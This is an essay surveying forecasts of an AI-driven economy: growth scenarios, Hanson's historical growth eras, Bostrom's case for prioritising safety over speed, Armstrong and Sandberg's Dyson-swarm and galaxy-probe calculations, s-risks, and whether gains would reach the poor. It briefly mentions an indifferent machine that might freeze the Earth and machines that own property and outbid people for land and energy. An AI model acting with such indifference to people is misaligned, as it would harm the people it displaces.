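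The extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* requires AI to outperform people at the vast majority of knowledge work and companies to adopt it quickly. AI would probably also have to be improving itself. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought this was closer to a thought experiment than a scenario. Others thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technical progress.

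That second criticism matters because Clark's argument is mainly about discovery. Even in the extreme scenario, faster innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1%. Nearly all the growth comes from automating office work that people already do. Korinek and colleagues explain that research still has to wait for physical tasks, and that their model omits some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. They call the effect on innovation a likely lower bound. The $44 trillion figure therefore neither supports nor refutes Clark's claim that AI will transform science.

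Anton Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads. It may still be hard to tell from this early evidence which scenario is unfolding, because in the model almost all the divergence between scenarios comes after 2027.

Output is also an imperfect measure of what people gain. As Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, the model does not account for whether people who lose their jobs could still afford what the economy produces. Workers' total income barely changes in the extreme scenario, so the benefit depends heavily on who owns the capital. But output can also understate the value of better health. If a cheap pill replaced years of expensive cancer treatment, measured output might fall even though patients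 were far better off.

### What past accelerations imply

The economist Robin Hanson based his forecast on history rather than on what AI can do. *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) divides the human past into eras of roughly steady growth, each much faster than the one before. For the early eras, Hanson estimated economic growth from population, because most people lived near subsistence and a larger economy mainly supported more people.

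| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 280 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | Three weeks to three months | 60 to 280 times |

Hanson counted between seven and ten doublings in each era, with ten so far in the industrial era, so another change may be due if the pattern holds. He thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause. Growth now depends on workers, who take decades to raise and educate, but factories could make machine workers much faster.

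The evidence for this forecast is too thin to support a doubling time of weeks, or a date. It comes from only two transitions, whose speed-ups differ by a factor of more than four, and nobody can tell from two cases how much a third might vary. The foraging figure also rests on rough guesses about how many people lived hundreds of thousands of years ago. Counting the first cities or the scientific revolution as separate transitions would give more transitions, each with a smaller jump.

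It does weaken the objection that nobody has ever seen such rapid growth. A farmer in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would not have predicted the industrial era. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario is slow by comparison, since an economy that doubles in five years grows only about three times as fast as Hanson's industrial one.

But faster growth doesn't necessarily make people better off. Farming supported far more people than foraging did, but most of them stayed poor for thousands of years. The next era might similarly multiply machines without making most people richer. Hanson expected wages to fall as machine workers became cheap, though people who owned investments could become very rich.

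### Pandemics, war and the order of dangers

A friendly superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers. It could spot a new virus early and design a vaccine within days, or find an asteroid and work out how to deflect it. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that this affects which technologies people should want first. A superintelligence that arrived before dangerous biotechnology and went well could help with it, whereas if the biotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it unaided and then survive the creation of superintelligence as well.

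Bostrom distinguished risks that build up while the world stays in a vulnerable state from risks that come with a single step. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, the risk over a century is about 9.5%, but only about 2% if superintelligence ends the danger after 20 years. Creating superintelligence is itself a risky step, so doing it early makes people safer overall only if hurrying adds less risk than it removes.

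The argument is most convincing for natural dangers such as asteroids, which do not adapt to human defences. It is less convincing for pandemics, because the knowledge that helps one person design a vaccine may help another design a pathogen. Clark said that AI able to accelerate science could also help people make biological or cyber weapons, and that governments had only "a small number of years" to act.

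Amodei is less hopeful about war than about disease. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because both sides in a conflict can use it and it could give dictators better propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, use it to secure military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperate. Peace would then depend on political choices and on winning the kind of contest that Rendall and colleagues think would make catastrophe more likely.

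*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, rejects the view that an aligned AI would solve all of humanity's other problems. If decades of technical progress arrive within a few years, the weapons those decades would have produced will too, and governments will have much less time to respond.

### Why delay could cost lives

If superintelligence would cure diseases, people it could have saved will die during every year of delay. Someone with a fatal illness may live for decades if a cure arrives next year, but gains nothing if it arrives after their death. The argument is especially strong on a person-affecting view, because a later start might still bring the same cures to future generations but would not help those who had already died.

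Delay harms people in this way only if the AI would have helped them and not killed them, so the case for speed is weaker if a pause would give researchers time to make AI safer. It is also weaker if more limited systems could deliver many of the same cures. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has already helped biologists without being a superintelligence. But Amodei's full forecast requires something much more general, so giving up superintelligence could still mean giving up many treatments.

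A cure also has to reach patients before it can save anyone. Amodei thinks medicines have a better record of reaching people than most technologies, because people generally use them once they exist. But he points out that many existing treatments still don't reach everyone who needs them, and that corruption, weak institutions and distrust of medicine could block new ones too. He is more confident that AI can invent cures than that it can overcome these obstacles.

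## The case for expansion through the universe

The gains that Amodei and Clark forecast would all be on Earth. But machines that could run mines and factories without people could also run them on other planets. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, think settlement of other star systems could begin within years or decades if AI sets off explosive industrial growth. The case for expansion combines the physical claim that an enormous region is within reach with the claim that filling it with life would be good.

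### How much of the universe is within reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Gravity keeps the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, but the gaps between such groups of galaxies keep widening. As a result, neither a spacecraft nor light leaving today could ever reach a galaxy beyond a certain distance. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. He calls everything within it the affectable universe, because nothing anyone does from now on can have an effect outside it. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

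Speed greatly affects how much of the universe a civilisation could settle. Craft that sustained a tenth of light speed would get a tenth as far as light in every direction, and so would reach only a thousandth of the volume.

The affectable universe also shrinks with time. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, or thousands of stars every second. This is only about one part in 5 billion of the total each year, so losing 1% would take 50 million years. A billion-year delay would lose about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others, and a civilisation that had stayed in our group would have only its 55 galaxies.

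Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or improves the chance of surviving until launch by that much. Even at light speed, settlers would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range and 100 billion to reach 99% of them, though many stars would still be burning when they arrived.

### From Mercury to other galaxies

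Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation could launch such a project. They wanted to know how easily one civilisation could spread because this bears on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in a universe so large and old. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that exists in nature and automate any task they can perform. From this they infer that people could build AI and self-replicating machines, which they treat as plausible within the next few millennia, though a singularity could bring both much sooner.

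The machines would begin by taking Mercury apart and turning it into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate mirrors and generators orbiting the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury supplies the first power. The machines use a tenth of the power to launch rock and metal into space, and take five years to turn each batch into collectors and put them in orbit. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the next batch is larger. The machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years, and remove most of it in the last four.

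Soares warned that an indifferent machine might freeze the Earth by building something like this. Builders who wanted to keep people alive would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, which receives only about one part in 2 billion of what the Sun gives off.

The swarm would then power the launch of probes to other galaxies. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and many other things from the material it finds on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator weighs 30 grams. They point out that an acorn can weigh one gram and still build a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight given in a cautious design from 1980. Information would add little weight, since they estimate that a gram of diamond could store all the world's data along with the minds of everyone in Britain.

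Electromagnetic guns or lasers would accelerate the probes, which would need to carry fuel only for stopping. The table compares three kinds of rocket for stopping them. The last two columns show how long the launches would need the swarm's entire output.

| Rocket used to stop | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
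|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg allow for losses in these times by assuming that the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into usable power and that the launchers waste half of that. They also assume two probes per galaxy at the slower speeds and 40 at the fastest, in case dust destroys some on the way. A replicator that arrived safely would land on a planet or asteroid, build its own Dyson swarm and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star.

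The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. They also assume that the probes coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them. A probe launched at half the speed of light travels about 4 billion light years, roughly half as far as a craft that maintained its speed. Ord suggests that settlers could recover the difference by breaking the journey into shorter trips and accelerating again at each stop.

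Ord thinks such journeys would be particularly hard for biological humans. The travellers would more likely be self-replicating machines, perhaps carrying digital minds or instructions for growing people on arrival. Such expansion could continue human civilisation or replace it, depending on what the machines built.

### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

The energy of all these stars is being lost while nobody uses it. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives it could have supported. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around the Milky Way, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then power 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every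 century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹ a second.

Because some people doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans. With ten billion around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, points out that earlier estimates of this kind count how many people could exist, not how many we should expect. But the totals are so large that the expected number stays large even after a heavy discount for uncertainty. If a civilisation had only a one-in-a-million chance of settling the supercluster so densely, the lower estimate would still come to ten million lives a second.

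Bostrom concludes from this that preventing extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, because extinction would lose the whole future, while delay would lose only the beginning of it.

Suppose the usable future lasts T years, each equally valuable, and humanity has a probability p of surviving to enjoy it. Counting in years, the expected value is pT. Now suppose that waiting d years would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. The expected value becomes (p + 0.01)(T − d), which is higher than before if

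d < 0.01T ÷ (p + 0.01).

A delay that raises the chance of survival from p to p + 0.01 is worth it if it uses up less than 0.01/(p + 0.01) of the usable future. Since p + 0.01 cannot exceed 1, a delay shorter than 1% of that future is always worth it. For a future of a billion years, 1% is 10 million years. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, the acceptable delay is about 12 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom says that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

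The number of lives multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the result is the same for 10²³ people as for 10³⁸ simulated minds. If the usable future lasts trillions of years, the main harm from waiting is the loss of galaxies, and by Ord's figures it takes 50 million years to lose 1% of them.

The result depends on valuing distant years as much as near ones. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year would accept a delay of only about one year for the same reduction in risk, if survival was already likely. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject such discounting. The result also assumes that possible people count, so someone who cares only about people alive today may reach a different answer. The formula gives the value of a reduction in risk but doesn't show that waiting would bring one. A delay of ten million years would be pointless if people learned nothing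 about alignment and were exposed to other dangers in the meantime.

### Why survival may not be enough

Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, since any civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide decent conditions. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a Forethought essay series, starts from the worry that a civilisation could provide them and still waste most of its opportunity.

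The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), separates the chance of avoiding a future worth roughly nothing, which it calls Surviving, from the value of the future if people do avoid it, which it calls Flourishing. In its example, the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is 10% as good as the best one people could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90% of that value with a probability of 80%, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

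The ratio changes sharply with the inputs. It rises to almost 10,000 if survival is 99% likely and the future is worth 1% of the best. It can reverse if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that survival is unlikely. With a 5% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best, removing the risk to survival would gain about twice as much as improving the future. Improving the future would gain more whenever the chance of survival is higher than the fraction of the best future that survivors would achieve.

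MacAskill and Moorhouse defend his low figure for that fraction by imagining a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily, free to do almost anything that does not harm others. They argue that even this future could contain a serious moral mistake. Its value might be tiny compared with what was possible, if a galaxy of good lives is worth billions of times more than one solar system of them. Its citizens might own digital minds that are conscious and deserve rights, or fill space with blissful but empty lives, when knowledge and friendship matter too. They might also let a few people claim most of the resources in space by getting there first.

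Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of many factors, so one bad factor can spoil the rest. A civilisation that scored 90% on each of ten factors would reach only 35% of the best feasible value. Moral failures in past and present societies make this risk more believable. Slavery and the subjugation of women lasted for centuries, often without seeming wrong to people at the time, and today people keep tens of billions of farm animals a year in misery.

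Moorhouse and MacAskill define these percentages through gambles, so someone who values a pleasant future at 10% of the best one would prefer an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction to a guaranteed pleasant future. Many people would refuse that gamble. They could accept that the future might contain serious mistakes and still reject the claim that most good futures are worth so little.

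MacAskill thinks the main weakness is instead that it is hard to do anything about the problem. People can work on preventing a pandemic, but it is much less clear how anyone today could improve a civilisation millions of years from now. He suggests preventing a few people from seizing power, giving AI good values as well as making it correctable, and settling early how people will govern space and treat digital minds. He wants a society that keeps many futures open and makes its large decisions carefully, so that it can find out what a good future would be rather than follow a fixed blueprint for utopia. This fits Ord's calculation, in which even a one-in-5-billion improvement in the quality of what settlers achieve justifies a year's delay.

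### Suffering on a vast scale

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, objects that MacAskill's model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, because it multiplies factors that run from zero to one. Expansion could multiply misery as easily as happiness. If settlers brought factory farming with them, or ran billions of suffering digital minds as workers, a larger civilisation would be worse. Researchers call the possibility of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk.

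How much this matters depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness. Suppose nine in ten settled futures are good, and the tenth contains as much suffering as each good one contains happiness. Expansion is clearly worthwhile on average if the two count equally, but if suffering counts ten times as much, the bad future outweighs the nine good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that on some views focused on suffering, the best outcome would be to leave most of the universe as a permanent nature preserve.

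Bostrom would reply that an advanced civilisation could afford to treat everyone well. But people can already afford to treat farm animals better and mostly do not, so wealth alone is weak protection. MacAskill accepts that s-risks might be the top priority for some people, depending on their values and on what they can do about the risks.

A stronger reply is that preventing expansion may be impossible. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation rich enough to launch probes will contain groups that want to, such as utilitarians, religious movements or space enthusiasts. Every such group would have to be stopped for as long as the technology exists. If that is impossible, people who worry about suffering would do better to influence who expands and under what rules. They would need to do so early, because once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies out of each other's reach,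 nobody could travel to a cruel settlement in another galaxy to stop it.

### Conflict between settlements

Spreading out protects a civilisation from local disasters such as nearby supernovas, and Armstrong and Sandberg think it also reduces the danger from internal wars. Ord is more cautious about the period before the groups of galaxies lose contact, when war or a destructive ideology could spread from one place to others. Messages between settlements might take millions of years, and a settlement's values could drift so far that it no longer shared its founders' aims.

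The incentives at the start may be worse. A government that feared rebels might escape to another galaxy could send "police probes" everywhere first. Two civilisations that would both rather leave the universe empty might still race to occupy it, because each fears what the other would do with the resources. Armstrong and Sandberg present this as a reason to expect expansion, but it is also a reason to fear it, since it resembles the race between states that Rendall and colleagues describe.

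Robin Hanson has argued that settlers who move in short hops will evolve towards fast, wasteful expansion, because the greediest always reach the next star first. Armstrong and Sandberg's answer is that direct launches leave little room for values to drift, since at most a few generations of replicators separate any settlement from the founders. The first launch could therefore fix values across the reachable universe. This would reduce conflict, but it would also spread any mistake in those values everywhere, which is the failure MacAskill fears.

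### Dust, dark energy and silent skies

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the force of a grenade. They calculate the number of probes needed per galaxy as e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front and ρ the density of dangerous dust. For a front of one square centimetre, this is about 31, which they round up to 40. Ten times as much dust would raise the number to more than 700 trillion.

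Two of the heavier probes per galaxy are enough if they are as narrow as the lighter ones, but a 35-tonne probe made mostly of uranium would then have to be a rod about 18 kilometres long. A wider probe would hit more dust. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that engineers could shield probes, for example by sending a light screen ahead to break up incoming particles, and that a magnetic sail might replace most of the fuel needed for stopping. These ideas are reasonable, but nobody has tested them at anywhere near these speeds.

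The limits could also change if the standard account of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, is wrong. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and the standard model sets w at −1. If w were above −1/3, the expansion would not accelerate and there would be no limit to the number of galaxies within reach. If w were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Ord wrote that measurements placed w within about 10% of −1, which could not rule out a value below −1. Krauss and Starkman (2000) argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that life could not last forever even if the expansion never tore matter apart. This does not undermine Bostrom's argument, which needs only a very long future.

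Another civilisation might have started expanding first. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that if people detected a distant expanding civilisation, it would almost certainly limit how far humans could expand. So far nobody has detected one, although Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half of light speed two billion years ago could have arrived here from more than 2.5 million galaxies. The lack of detections may mean that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would leave humans free to expand. It may also mean that such journeys are impossible. Armstrong and Sandberg find this hard to believe because the barrier would have to stop every species, but a physical barrier such as dust would affect every species.

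If travel between galaxies fails, the case for expansion is weaker but still holds. The Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars, and Bostrom's comparison of risk with delay applies to a region of any size.

### What expansion offers people alive today

Nobody alive now will see most of the reachable galaxies settled unless medicine extends life by billions of years. Because technological forecasts have failed so often, Bostrom thought it unwise to assume less than a 1% chance that some living people would survive to benefit. Even a small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth a lot, but the benefit is enormous only if extra resources keep making a life better. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, but he suggested that advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, where the returns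 may not diminish in the same way.

People alive today are more likely to benefit from expansion within the solar system. If Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule is right, a Dyson swarm of solar collectors would be complete 31 years after work began and would supply about ten trillion times as much power as humanity now uses. How much of that power reached ordinary people would depend on who owned the collectors.

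## The case that the gains would go to the wealthy and miss the poor

A Dyson swarm would not enrich someone who owned none of it and had nothing its owners wanted to buy. Stephen Hawking made the general point in 2015 while answering questions on Reddit. In a world where machines produced everything people need, he said, everyone could live in luxurious leisure if the wealth were shared, but most people could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against redistribution.

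The argument assumes that machines will replace human work, so a larger share of income would go to the owners of capital. A small minority own most of that capital. People whose work nobody needs would gain nothing by going on strike, so they would lose much of their power to demand a share. The owners would then make no transfers to them, or would stop after a while. Poor countries would fare worst, because they own little of the technology and their citizens cannot vote in the countries that own it.

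### When automation lowers wages

During the Industrial Revolution, David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery and concluded that it was hurting workers. The economist Paul Krugman explains that Ricardo was thinking of technology that raises the demand for capital and lowers the demand for labour. If the effect is strong enough, wages fall even while the economy grows.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model the extreme case, in which machines can do everything workers do. They write output Y as

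Y = F(K, H + M),

where K is ordinary capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because the formula simply adds H and M, employers don't care which they hire, and a worker can earn no more than a machine that does the same job. Doubling every input doubles output.

For example, suppose output is the square root of K × (H + M), and the economy starts with 100 units of capital, 100 workers and no machine workers.

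| | Capital | Human workers | Machine workers | Output | Total human wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Machine workers arrive | 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |
| Owners add more capital | 400 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |
| Capital cannot grow, machine workers multiply | 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |

When the machine workers arrive, each worker has less equipment and adds less to output, so human wages halve. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that when one more machine worker is added, the owners of capital gain what that machine produces plus exactly what the existing workers lose.

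Capital now earns more, so its owners build more of it. In the simplest case, wages return to their old level while labour's share of income stays low. If machines and equipment kept increasing together, that share would approach zero without any worker earning less than before. Korinek and Stiglitz say this would not be too bad for workers, provided they care only about how much they earn, not how it compares with what others earn.

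In the last row, the other input is something nobody can make more of, such as land. Wages keep falling as machines multiply, and landowners collect the gains. Rising rents can also hurt workers whose wages hold steady. Someone who earns 100 and pays 30 in rent has 70 left for everything else, but only 40 if richer people bid the rent up to 60.

Inventors can also take a share of the gains, because patents, trade secrets and market dominance let them charge buyers more than their inventions cost to develop. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that shorter patents would pass the savings on to consumers sooner, at the risk of slowing invention.

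### How far the labour share would have to fall

Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages would fall from 60 to 50. If the labour share fell only to 20%, total wages would rise to 200. Total wages would stay at 60 if the share fell to 6%, because a tenfold fall in the share cancels a tenfold rise in output.

Workers do worst when automation is strong and growth is weak. If output only doubled, from 100 to 200, while labour's share fell from 60% to 20%, workers' income would fall from 60 to 40.

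The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think workers' share of income will eventually fall to almost nothing. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, their owners earn less on each one and workers become more valuable.

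The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to equipment and firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. Accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income when the elasticity is below 1 and raises it when the elasticity is above 1. Most estimates for the past are below 1. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise above 1 once robots can use tools in place of workers, because owners could then keep adding both robots and tools.

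*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply in the economics newsletter Economic Forces, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. To reach 100%, machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever. Capital can keep growing only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. If savers want 3% a year, and AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models keep appearing, a machine has to return more than 33% a year. If returns fell below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps when its share was 70% or 80%.

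This is a good objection to the prediction that the labour share would fall to zero, but workers can lose from a smaller fall. The objection matters more for how much workers might gain. A labour share of 20% to 30% in an economy ten times as large would give them between three and five times what they earn now, although they would still fall far behind the owners of capital.

### Would people keep paying for human work?

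Even if robots could do everything, some people would still want to hear a human sing. Trammell takes up this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines someone whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so this person has just a mild taste for human work. If L stays at 1 while K rises from 1 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9% to 52% to 99%. By then people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them.

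Trammell nevertheless doubts that this would happen, because machines would keep inventing new things for people to want. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of extra horses and yurts and spend most of their income on singers. But people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Human services also take up the customer's time. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, someone might turn down a free concert by a human singer to spend the evening on that instead.

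Trammell compares the appeal of human work to loyalty to a brand. The original Coca-Cola made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, because companies kept inventing other drinks. The comparison is suggestive, but people may care more about whether a human is singing than about which company made their soda. Trammell calls his own arguments "of varying rigor". He also notes that a high labour share might not help most workers if a few star entertainers earned nearly all of it.

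Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, is more hopeful about work. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he argues that people found valuable new work after machines took over most farm labour. But former farm workers could move to jobs that machines could not do. If machines could do the new jobs too, people would have to rely on customers who prefer humans, or on tasks left to people because machines are more useful elsewhere.

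All of this could happen without wages falling. Trammell expects wages to rise on the most straightforward assumptions, because robots and people would specialise in different tasks and trade. But he thinks wages could fall to zero if, for example, machine-made experiences were so good that nobody wanted to spend time on human ones.

### Why ownership might stay concentrated

Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%.

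Even a 1% share of capital can be worth a lot in a rich enough economy. Suppose Americans owned all capital in those proportions, and wages fell from 60 to 50 as in the example above. Income from capital would rise from 40 to 950, and the poorer half's share of it from 0.4 to 9.5. That gain nearly equals the wages lost by all workers, so the poorer half would probably come out ahead. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. They would have only their lower wages, so they could lose even if the poorer half gained on average.

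The kind of capital people own also matters. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect cheap houses to gain little value from automation, because they aren't useful for robot factories and the very rich wouldn't compete to buy them.

They also expect the wealth gap between owners to widen. The rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because the fastest-growing companies often stay private, which keeps most small investors out. If two equal fortunes grow by 20% and 10% a year, the first will be more than 75 times as large as the second after 50 years. Today a founder with a good idea can sometimes overtake an heir. Once machines can generate the ideas too, founders lose this way of getting rich, and inheritance matters more.

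Korinek and Stiglitz describe another danger, specific to a singularity in which people merge with machines. If people could buy greater intelligence, the wealthiest could become far more capable than everyone else. They would then earn more and could buy further improvements before others could afford the first ones.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives reasons why early fortunes might not dominate forever. If everyone had equally good AI investment advisers, everyone might earn the same returns and the gap would stop widening. Rich people might also divide their wealth among many children, though the post expresses doubt that enough of them would. It also suggests that new gaps could open among people who start with little, because returns in the first years could be enormous. For example, someone who invests half of a $50,000 basic income at a thousandfold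 return has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent everything has only the next payment. Both would still have far less than someone who turned $1 billion into $1 trillion over the same period. The example assumes that the payments arrive and that small investors can buy the same assets as large ones, and both assumptions are disputed.

### Why transfers might not come or might not last

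Poor people could live well without owning anything if those who gained paid them enough. Korinek and Stiglitz note that the winners from a new technology gain more than the losers lose, so the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, provided redistribution does not waste too much. However, the economics does not guarantee that the winners would pay this compensation.

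Astral Codex Ten describes one reason to doubt that governments would share the gains with the poor. Democracies redistribute wealth partly because a powerful country needs a strong economy, which has required educated, independent workers. Those workers gained enough power to demand the vote, then used it to demand a share of the wealth. If machines did the work, a government could neglect its citizens without weakening the country.

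Korinek and Stiglitz make a similar point about education. Factory owners benefited when governments paid to educate workers, and in time the wages of almost all workers rose. Owners of intelligent machines would have no such reason to support schools, and they could spend part of their growing wealth on resisting taxes. Trammell and Patel add that robot soldiers could make a revolution much easier to suppress.

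But Trammell and Patel also think redistribution should become easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work and start businesses, and they would no longer need to. People also don't have to be useful at work to have power. Trammell and Patel suggest that a society could preserve ordinary people's ability to cause enough trouble that the rich have to listen to them. The essay acknowledges that this would be dangerous if it left people able to make biological weapons.

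Taxing capital could also backfire. Economic Forces argues that if savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will invest less when capital is taxed. As long as production still needs workers, less capital means lower wages. This effect is stronger when capital can multiply or move abroad more easily, so the conditions that make inequality grow quickly also make capital hard to tax.

According to Slashdot, Stratechery calls it contradictory to suppose that AI would do everything while property law stayed the same. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes today's shareholders would keep their shares through a singularity. But the collapse of property law would not necessarily help the poor, because whoever controlled the machines could keep the wealth without legally owning it. Astral Codex Ten considers it unlikely that a benevolent superintelligence would even out people's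 wealth, because companies and governments would both rather build machines that obey them.

In the bleakest case Korinek and Stiglitz consider, machines own property themselves, and rich people eventually lose too. The machines multiply faster than people and outbid them for land and energy. People without useful skills lose income first, and later most people cannot afford to raise enough children to replace themselves. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people may need permanent, unsellable rights to some land and energy, since they might otherwise be tempted to sell too early.

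### Why poor countries could fare worst

Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have many workers who produce far more once companies bring in modern equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel cite a 2021 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz arguing that this advantage disappears when machines can replace workers. A company that once opened a factory abroad to save on wages could then build it anywhere.

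Countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. If one country had 20 times as much as another and both doubled their capital every five years, the poorer country would grow quickly but the richer one would still have 20 times as much. The transition could be harder, because a country that depends on exporting clothes might lose its customers to automated factories before it owned many machines.

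Some poor countries have oil or minerals that a machine economy would need. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5% of world income comes from natural resources, and foreigners own much of the resources in developing countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

Democracy offers poor countries less protection, because someone in Malawi cannot vote for higher taxes on American shareholders. But these countries could benefit from machines they did not own, which is the best reason for hope. An AI doctor that cost a few cents to consult would be worth most to people who have no doctor now. If the price fell far enough, poor countries could gain a great deal without closing the income gap.

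### Becoming poorer, falling behind and losing power

People who say the gains would miss the poor may be making any of three complaints, and each depends on different premises.

| Complaint | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The poor become poorer | Wages fall, or the price of necessities such as housing rises faster than wages. The poor own too little capital to make up the loss, and transfers do not cover it. |
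| The poor gain less than others | Capital earns most of the new income, a minority own most of the capital, and transfers do not even out the difference. |
| The poor lose power | Those who control the machines no longer need other people's work or consent, and political institutions do not restrain them. |

A small transfer could prevent the poor from becoming poorer. If output rose from 100 to 1,000 and wages fell from 60 to 50, a tax of just over 1% on the 950 units of capital income would replace the lost wages. Rapid growth therefore makes the poor much more likely to fall behind the rich than to fall into absolute poverty, unless the owners of capital refuse to pay even that much or the payments do not reach everyone.

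Transfers do less to protect people's power than their incomes. If one government owned every machine and paid every citizen the same generous income, nobody would be poor or fall behind. But if citizens could not remove that government, they would depend on its goodwill for everything they had. An economy could also be very unequal while voters kept enough power to change the rules later.

### Who would own the rest of the universe

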